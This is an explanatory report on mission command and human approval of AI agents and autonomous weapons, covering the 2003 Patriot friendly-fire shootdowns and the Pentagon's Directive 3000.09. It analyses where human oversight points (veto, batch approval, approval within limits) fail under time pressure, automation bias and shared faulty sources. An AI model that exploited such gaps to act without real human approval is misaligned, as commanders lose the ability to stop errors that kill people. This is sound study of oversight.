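# Mission command and human approval of AI agents in military operations

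## Mission command, AI agents and the kinds of human approval

Mission command is a way of running armed forces in which a superior states what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to decide how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all say they follow it. NATO has also adopted it as its command philosophy. Armed forces are now giving some of this freedom to programs that plan operations or nominate targets, and to weapons that select what to hit. Officers given such freedom have years of training and can face a court martial for abusing it. Neither safeguard applies to software, so militaries usually require human approval at some point between the machine's proposal and the resulting action. How much protection the approval gives depends on when it comes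 and what the person giving it knows.

### Where mission command came from

In the decades after Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for a better way to command large armies over long fronts. According to the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), their debate centred on the realization that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and could respond faster if they had the authority to decide. Technology was another reason to delegate, since, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the distances and speeds of nineteenth-century warfare had made it impossible to direct a whole battle from the centre.

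Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted orders to name the main objective and the specific missions and to leave tactical detail to subordinates. One of his reasons was that a commander who keeps intervening takes over others' work and soon has more tasks than one person can perform. An officer who must approve every action of a fast machine has the same problem.

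The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888, and later writers called them *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". Historians dispute that modern mission command descends directly from those regulations. *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* (Fazekas, 2023) cites Robert Citino and Ricardo Herrera, who argue that the *Auftragstaktik* described in American doctrine never existed. German documents of the period used the phrase "independence of subordinate commanders" when discussing command, not the word *Auftragstaktik*. Fazekas attributes much of the modern idea to the US Army's study of how German commanders fought on the Eastern Front in the Second World War. The term "mission command" entered British doctrine in 1995 and US Army doctrine in 2003.

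### What the doctrine asks for

The 2019 manual remains the Army's current statement of the idea. It lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) gives the same seven. (Older American texts can confuse. From 2012 the Army also used "mission command" for a staff function and for the networks and procedures that support a commander, and it dropped both uses in 2019.)

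Competence and trust come first because commanders give more freedom to people whose work they have seen. Shared understanding means that superior and subordinate have the same picture of the situation and the purpose, and the manual warns that it can fade. Commander's intent states the purpose of the operation and the desired end state. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Mission orders state the result and leave the method open. Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then acting within the intent without new orders. The manual treats this as a duty, not just a permission. Risk acceptance means that commanders knowingly take some risk for the mission. The manual distinguishes this from gambling, which is risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

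The manual illustrates initiative with the invasion of Sicily. On the night of 9–10 July 1943, 3,400 American paratroopers set out to form a buffer ahead of the Seventh Army's amphibious landing. Winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones, but small groups attacked where they landed. They cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed German and Italian troops. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The manual credits a popular military website for the story, which may be somewhat embellished. Still, it shows how the principles fit together. The plan had collapsed and many of the men had no senior officer to ask, but they could act because they knew the purpose of the operation.

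### Command, control and responsibility

The Army manual distinguishes command from control. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. Only a person can hold it, not a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. It includes collecting information, coordinating units and correcting course. A commander can therefore loosen control without giving up any command. The air movement and landing in an air assault need precise timing and tight control, while a pursuit leaves subordinates a good deal of room. In deciding how much control to use, commanders are expected to weigh, among other things, the level of risk, the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity, and how much training, trust and shared understanding the unit has. They can reasonably consider the same factors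 when the subordinate is a machine.

Authority and responsibility also come apart. Commanders can delegate authority, and they also decide which decisions to keep for themselves. They cannot delegate responsibility. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they used their authority, and the commander remains answerable for what they did. With software, half of this arrangement is missing. A court can convict and punish a commander who errs, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* points out, but not a robot. The responsibility has to rest with people, and the person who approved the action is an obvious candidate. (Whether machines can meet the other principles of mission command is a separate matter, on which Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" for several of them.)

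One drawback of requiring approval is that it moves decisions back up the chain of command. In Air University's *Mission Command*, a digest of papers by serving officers, Captain Stephanie Albanese argues that once AI gives every level of command the same live picture, senior commanders will see less need to leave decisions to subordinates. Major Salvatore Corrado describes senior leaders who watch the data feeds and step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, which reduces trust. These are arguments more than measurements. Still, an army that demands a senior signature for each machine action may protect civilians better but lose the speed and flexibility for which it adopted mission command.

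### AI agents, decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing its own next action. If a staff officer needs a supply route, a plain chatbot would write a suggestion, while an agent could query a map database, find a closed bridge in an engineer report, pull fuel figures from another unit's records, and draft the order. People compare agents with subordinates because the officer specified none of those steps.

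A decision-support system gathers information, proposes options or nominates targets but does not apply force. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide its possible functions into describing a situation, predicting what may happen and recommending what to do. Under the US definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Such a system need not contain any AI, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons.

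"Agent" describes how software works, while the other two terms describe its part in the use of force. An agent that reads intelligence reports and drafts a target list is decision support. If the same agent is connected to a launcher and can fire without human approval, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon system. Sometimes a single setting makes the difference. Blanchard and Bruun cite the US Patriot missile system, which fires by itself in "auto-fire" mode but leaves the decision to an operator in manual mode. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for even finer categories. It separates processing intelligence from nominating targets, and it discusses "last mile targeting", in which AI guides a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost contact with its operator.

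An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human accepts the result and acts on it. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a system for spotting temporary command centres, which may classify a peaceful gathering as enemy activity if its training data do not adequately reflect local religious or cultural practices. Someone who knows the area might notice the mistake.

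Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can reduce the human to a "passive approver". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will be especially prone to it as their confidence in the systems grows. Even careful checking has limits, because a system that ranks targets also influences which ones the user looks at. An approver who examines every proposal on the screen may never learn what the ranking left out. Pfaff, in *Fighting with Data*, describes a shift in staff work from assembling information to interpreting it and judging its uncertainty. This division of labour is attractive, but people who assembled none of the information may find its gaps harder to see.

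### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior US military leadership, sets out six phases:

1. The commander defines the end state and objectives.
2. Staff develop and prioritize targets.
3. They analyse which capabilities could produce the desired effect.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
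5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the result.

In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Decision-support systems can help in almost all of them, though Blanchard and Bruun regard their use in setting objectives as more aspiration than reality. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes two ways through this cycle. In deliberate targeting, there is time to put the target into a plan or a daily tasking order. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear too late for that, in a short sequence inside the execution phase. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) name its steps as find, fix, track, target and engage. Operators detect something that may be a target, establish what and where it is, keep it under observation, choose a weapon and check the restrictions, and then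 strike. Assessment follows. In a comment on the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), Italy places positive identification at the "fix" step, so a person who approves the strike two steps later is relying on an identification that a person or a system has already made.

The level of the approver can also change. The U.S. Air Force calls a target "sensitive" if the expected effects of attacking it on civilians, property or the environment exceed a threshold for notifying national authorities. Time-sensitive targets need an immediate response. A target that is both is difficult for the approver because there are strong reasons both for senior review and for a quick decision.

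### Five kinds of approval

An approval point is a step in a chain of decisions where nothing further happens until a human agrees. Some forms of human oversight have none. In public debate, people usually classify oversight by the human's position relative to the loop. A human "in the loop" must act before the system can proceed, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" cannot intervene once it is running. The table compares these phrases with five terms that are more precise.

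| Kind | What the human does | Place in the targeting steps | Relation to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | Agrees to each single action before it happens | At "target", just before "engage" | In |
| Batch approval | Agrees to a list or plan of many actions at once | At the commander's decision, before execution | In for the list, often not for the single strike |
| Approval within limits | Agrees in advance to any action inside stated bounds of place, time, target type and risk | Before execution, at the latest on activation | In while setting the limits, on or out afterwards |
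| Veto | Stops the action in time, or it goes ahead | Between "target" and "engage" | On |
| Review afterwards | Examines the result and corrects orders, settings or permissions | At assessment | Out for the action under review |

Requiring approval for each action gives a human the most chances to catch a mistake, but it also takes the most time and needs a working link to the weapon. Moltke's objection about workload applies once the actions come quickly.

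Batch approval suits deliberate targeting. It lets the approver see the whole plan and judge the combined harm of strikes that look acceptable individually. But a long list leaves less attention for each target. An officer with one hour to review 100 targets has 36 seconds for each. Information can also become outdated between approval and the strike, for example if families move into a building that was empty when the officer approved the list.

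Approval within limits is closest to mission command, since the limits partly serve the purpose of the commander's intent. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as executing general decisions that humans made in advance, for instance about types of target, which the weapon then applies to particular objects. The human has judged the category rather than each case. Narrow limits on area, duration and target type make that judgement safer, but the person setting them cannot foresee everything the weapon will encounter.

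Giving a supervisor a veto over an AI agent's actions resembles an accepted practice among human officers. The U.S. Army wants subordinates, where possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander refuses. This saves time and has few drawbacks when the two officers know each other. With a machine, treating silence as consent is a problem because a supervisor who is distracted, unsure or cut off lets the action through without deciding anything.

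Reviewing an AI agent's actions afterwards can prevent a repeat of an error if somebody finds out what happened and has the power to change the system's settings or withdraw it. Such a review is not strictly a form of approval, and it comes too late to save the victims of the first error.

Real operations combine these kinds of approval. A commander may approve a list on Monday, a drone may later search within fixed limits, and an operator may be able to veto the final dive. It is true but not very informative to say that such an operation had "a human in the loop", because the phrase doesn't specify which decision the human made. Three questions are more informative, and they apply to both an air defence battery and a program that drafts orders.

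- **Where did a human exercise judgement?** It may have been long before the strike, when engineers defined a target profile or a commander set the limits, and the person at the console may have added little.
- **What did that human know?** A proposal on a screen is rarely enough. The approver also needs context: the purpose of the action, the sources behind it and their age, the alternatives, the doubts, and who else may be harmed.
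- **Could the approval have stopped an error?** That takes enough time, a working means of refusal, the authority to use it, and some sign that would have let a competent person see that the proposal was wrong.

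## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003: a veto that failed

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Soldiers at the consoles could have prevented both shootdowns, but their screens showed each aircraft as an enemy missile, and they had about a minute to act in the first case and seconds in the second.

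### What the crews could see and do

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station on a truck and several launchers. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the radar feeds a computer in the control station, which manages the launch. The missile flies towards a calculated intercept point and uses its own radar for the final approach. Two soldiers sit in the station, and a battalion command post directs several batteries.

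The computer classifies each track (its running record of one object in the air) partly by flight profile and partly by "identification friend or foe", or IFF. For IFF, the battery sends a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The screen shows the classification as a symbol. An operator who doubts the symbol can open a tab with more data, including the object's speed.

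Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires the operator to approve each action, while its automatic mode leaves the operator only a veto. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, much busier airspace, where misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came too fast for semi-automatic operation.

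In 2003 the Patriot batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, reports that as the aircraft began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The screen showed it as one coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, received no answer and fired. Their missile instantly killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003)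 names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

Much had gone wrong before that minute. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded these into the battery's equipment. They might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider air picture that might have identified the aircraft as friendly.

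The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so waiting looked dangerous.

It is not clear whether this crew approved the shot or failed to veto it. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, but it did not specify the mode. Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns.

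### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Nobody was hurt. Commanders had meanwhile told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before any engagement. In effect, their order required human approval before firing, whereas the system otherwise offered only a veto.

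Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. The sequence below combines Hawley's account with the US Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

1. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also designated it a missile.
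2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target.
3. The tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order was enough to start an engagement. Two missiles launched.

White saw the flashes and tried to evade, but the missiles reached the jet in under ten seconds.

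The accounts disagree about the third step. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered a launch. According to Hawley, the director only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire by itself. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC report on NBC News Clone, quotes the official summary as saying that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of proper procedures. That wording fits Hawley's version better. If Hawley is right, there was a point at which a human had to approve the launch, but the director gave that approval without realizing it.

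Hawley attributes the false missile track to radar interference. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, explains how this could happen. When two nearby radars illuminate the same aircraft, one may receive an echo of the other's pulse and treat it as its own. A radar calculates distance by multiplying half the echo's travel time by the speed of light. In Postol's example, a timing error of 0.1 milliseconds places a "ghost" about 15 kilometres beyond the real aircraft. Because the radar is looking upward, the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft, and at certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, its speed and descent resemble those of a ballistic missile. Hawley believes the interceptor reached the place where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet.

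### What the inquiries concluded

US Central Command found no negligence in the loss of the Tornado. It concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied, but counted the rules among the causes because they did not stop a crew from attacking a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.

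In the F/A-18 case, Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The reports came from two batteries and a command post. If their radars were interfering with each other, as Postol suggests, the agreement was poor evidence, because the same fault could have misled all of them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the Patriots in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, and Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

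The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign and found that the encrypted IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

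With so many friendly sorties and so few missiles, even a very accurate classifier gives unreliable alarms. If the software had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles, and half of all alarms would have been wrong. The true record was worse, as *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reports that ghost missiles appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Most of them did not lead to a launch, so the human checks must have worked at least some of the time. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes one such case before the war, when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into an operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

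Hawley's team investigated at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, who had asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley describes the team's two main findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to monitor the rest, a job that people do badly. The crews also relied on the automation more than it deserved. Hawley avoids blaming them too much, since they did what their training and commanders had taught them. The Army's board criticized that training for drilling fixed routines instead of critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

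### Too much trust or too little information?

Hawley, the Defense Science Board and the RAF board all say that the Army trained crews to trust the system. Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference. Because of the identification problems, operators had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to go on. The Army had known about many of the faults from testing and had not fixed them. Ding thinks the decisive errors came years earlier, when the Army and Raytheon developed the software with too little feedback from the soldiers who would use it.

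The Tornado case supports Ding. The crew did check, and the missing IFF reply confirmed what the symbol showed. A more sceptical officer would have had little basis for doubt besides a general feeling that the computer might be wrong. British press coverage in the AI Incident Database called the crew inexperienced, but the RAF board said they were fully trained. Both may be true, because the training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

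The F/A-18 case is more mixed. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, relied on unnamed Army sources for the events of that night. They said that the symbol looked highly credible and unlike any earlier false track, and that the missiles left before anyone could check the speed data. Minutes later, White's wingman also appeared on the screen as an enemy missile. A battery about 100 miles to the south had orders to launch, but its officers had more time, waited to look at the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White was cut off from the command post when its screen showed 15 missiles at once. Its officers had the authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and held fire.

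The southern battery's experience suggests that time and data could be enough for a veto to work, even with crews trained to trust the system. The second incident shows how quickly that trust could disappear, although 15 simultaneous missiles were also much less plausible than one. This evidence is thin because the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not fully reconstruct what happened.

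The two explanations also overlap, because crews need to know how often a machine is wrong to judge how far to trust it. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. If those crews had known, they would have had a reason to open the speed tab first.

For a veto to work, the operator therefore needs a working stop button, enough time to check, information that does not come from the same faulty source, and practice in rejecting convincing false alarms. These crews could hardly get that practice because Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the ghost tracks. CNA (2018), a US research organization, similarly concluded from its analysis of recent military operations that controlling only the final trigger pull will not adequately protect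 civilians.

### When there is no time to ask

The failed veto does not mean that a human should approve every shot. According to a timeline in Postol's slides, Iraq's short-range missiles took about three to four minutes from launch to impact, and the actual warning was 30 to 45 seconds. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high degree of automation, because operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

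After the second shootdown, the Air Force overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested.

As a possible compromise, commanders could approve automatic fire within limits. They could allow it only against missile types the enemy is known to have, and keep it out of safe return corridors for aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended. Tighter criteria might well have saved the Tornado. They would have done less to protect White, because the ghost track resembled a real Iraqi missile.

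### What changed, and what carries over to AI agents

The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the improvised use of standby and restored approval per action in place of the veto. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer, that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry called for an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

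Patriot followed rules written by engineers, so investigators could see that its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and recommend narrower ones. An AI agent built on a language model has no comparable list to correct, and it can attach a persuasive written explanation to a wrong proposal. The Patriot record is therefore useful for studying human supervision, but not for estimating how often such agents will make mistakes. A staff officer supervising an agent may be better placed than a Patriot operator, because the officer often has hours to review a draft order and can consult a source that the agent did not use. A headquarters can also plant wrong proposals in its exercises and count how many its staff reject.

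## The US rule on human judgment over the use of force

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons (Department of Defense, 2012). It replaced the text in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls this the first major update. Both versions require developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy allows some weapons to choose and attack targets that no human has seen, which makes it more permissive than the "human in the loop" summary that Pentagon officials often give.

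### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. The categories correspond roughly to the kinds of approval described earlier.

| Category | What the weapon may do once activated | Usual kind of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Approval per action or batch approval |
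| Operator-supervised autonomous | Select and attack targets while an operator can step in and stop it | Approval within limits, plus a veto |
| Other autonomous | Select and attack targets without further operator input | Approval within limits |

A weapon is semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets or groups of targets to attack. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer the missile.

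The category also depends on how a military uses the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The drone can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. In practice, the Altius works as a semi-autonomous weapon.

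The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion covers a good deal of military AI.

### Why the standard does not require approval per action

The rule requires weapons to be designed to allow human judgment, but that judgment can come well before the shot. Officials who review a new weapon check whether commanders and operators can exercise judgment in the "planning and employment processes" its developers intend. An autonomous weapon, by definition, can engage targets without an operator approving each one. If "appropriate" judgment required that approval, no autonomous weapon could pass, and the Pentagon would have no reason to review them.

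The rule is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of human judgment varies with the circumstances, such as what the weapon does, where it operates and how it might fail. This is reasonable, because a crew with 30 seconds to stop a ballistic missile cannot follow the same procedure as a staff with a week to plan an attack on a bridge.

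Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete:

- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator.
- The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which ones the system will perform.

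Clear controls of this kind might have warned the tactical director in the F/A-18 case that a ready launcher would fire by itself.

But the directive contains no figures for how many seconds an operator needs, how many targets one person may supervise or how old the intelligence may be. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for copying the judgment standard from 2012 without clearing up its ambiguity. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, sees the flexibility as an advantage. He explains in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology. Both are right, but the flexibility makes it hard for an outsider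 to show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

Many campaigners and some governments prefer the term "meaningful human control" to the US wording of "human judgment". The word "control" suggests that a person can still influence what the weapon does after deciding to use it, whereas judgment may end with that decision. But meaningful human control has no agreed definition either, and someone who counts tight limits on time and place as control may approve of the same weapons as the Pentagon.

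### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development begins and before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

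Before development, the reviewers examine the design and test plans, including whether the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for realistic testing, trained operators, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, mission or environment requires a new review. This requirement could become difficult to apply to AI weapons, because developers may update a model often and each update may look minor.

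Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

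Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the weapons exempt from senior review may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs senior review, but the directive does not ban it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

A system like Patriot in automatic mode would probably fit the exemption for defending bases, since its intended targets are missiles. But restricting targets to materiel protects people only when the system classifies targets correctly, and the three airmen who died in 2003 were in aircraft that the computer had classified as missiles. Exempt weapons skip only the extra scrutiny from senior officials. They must still meet the judgment standard and go through testing.

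Review at this stage is valuable, since Ding traced the decisive Patriot errors to development. But the reviewers approve a type of weapon and its planned use, so they cannot know whether a particular commander will have good information when using it.

### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case in which the definitions are difficult to apply. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the drones may search for them.

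At launch, the swarm is semi-autonomous because a human selected the tank formation it targets. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, and it excludes types of target, such as a model of tank.

Suppose the tanks can drive across country at 30 kilometres per hour. In the 20 minutes before the launch, each could have moved up to 10 kilometres from where reconnaissance saw it, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The circle keeps growing while the drones are in flight. If the drones search all of it for anything that looks like the right model, they are selecting targets by type. They might find a tank from a different unit, a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, or a tank that has stopped beside a crowded clinic.

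If a surveillance aircraft followed each tank continuously, the swarm would still be attacking vehicles that a human had selected, although their surroundings might have changed. If the aircraft lost track of the tanks, the software would be selecting the targets, and the swarm would be operating as an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon this way without senior approval, unless one of the exemptions applies.

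Just Security considers it uncertain whether the swarm may continue, and asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a group must be. The existing text partly settles the question by requiring a weapon that cannot finish the attack within the intended limits to break off or get more input. An officer who approved an attack on a column on an open road has not clearly approved a search of the villages on either side. But if the officer had ordered the swarm to destroy all tanks in the sector within the hour, the same search might match the officer's intentions, even though it would need the review for autonomous weapons. The wording of the order therefore matters a great deal, but the directive sets no minimum standard for its precision.

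A commander would probably want a human patrol to pursue the scattered tanks, and would call this disciplined initiative. But the patrol would look at each tank and its surroundings before firing. A commander who cannot count on the drones to do the same could have the approval expire as soon as the formation splits up or the track is lost.

### The duties of people who plan attacks

The law of armed conflict addresses the same problem by placing duties on people. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They may not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent during the attack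 that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, those carrying it out must cancel or suspend it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

None of this requires a human to approve each shot, but the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) explains why autonomy makes the duties harder to fulfil. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The weapon reacts to whatever matches its "target profile", a generalized description of a kind of target, so the user may struggle to anticipate and limit the effects. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that estimating civilian harm and recognizing surrender require judging the particular context.

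In the tank example, the commander may have done everything properly at launch, but the duty to suspend the attack then has little effect, because nothing can "become apparent" to a commander who receives no new information. If commanders know when planning an attack that nobody will be able to look again, they should arguably set tighter limits on time and area.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report citing The Washington Post, and there appears to be no public text as of early December. The Pentagon may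 have finished an update without releasing it, but for now the 2023 directive is the only version outsiders can examine.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor with a veto could meet that definition, and someone who reviews the results afterwards might also meet it in slow-moving tasks. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable, but it neither repeats the judgment standard nor orders the Pentagon to drop it.

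Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast and that taking humans out of these decisions would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

A revision of the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces choose what to attack, goes further than the memorandum. The Pentagon approved the revision in April but did not announce or publish it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions. It forecasts a shift to systems "where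 AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

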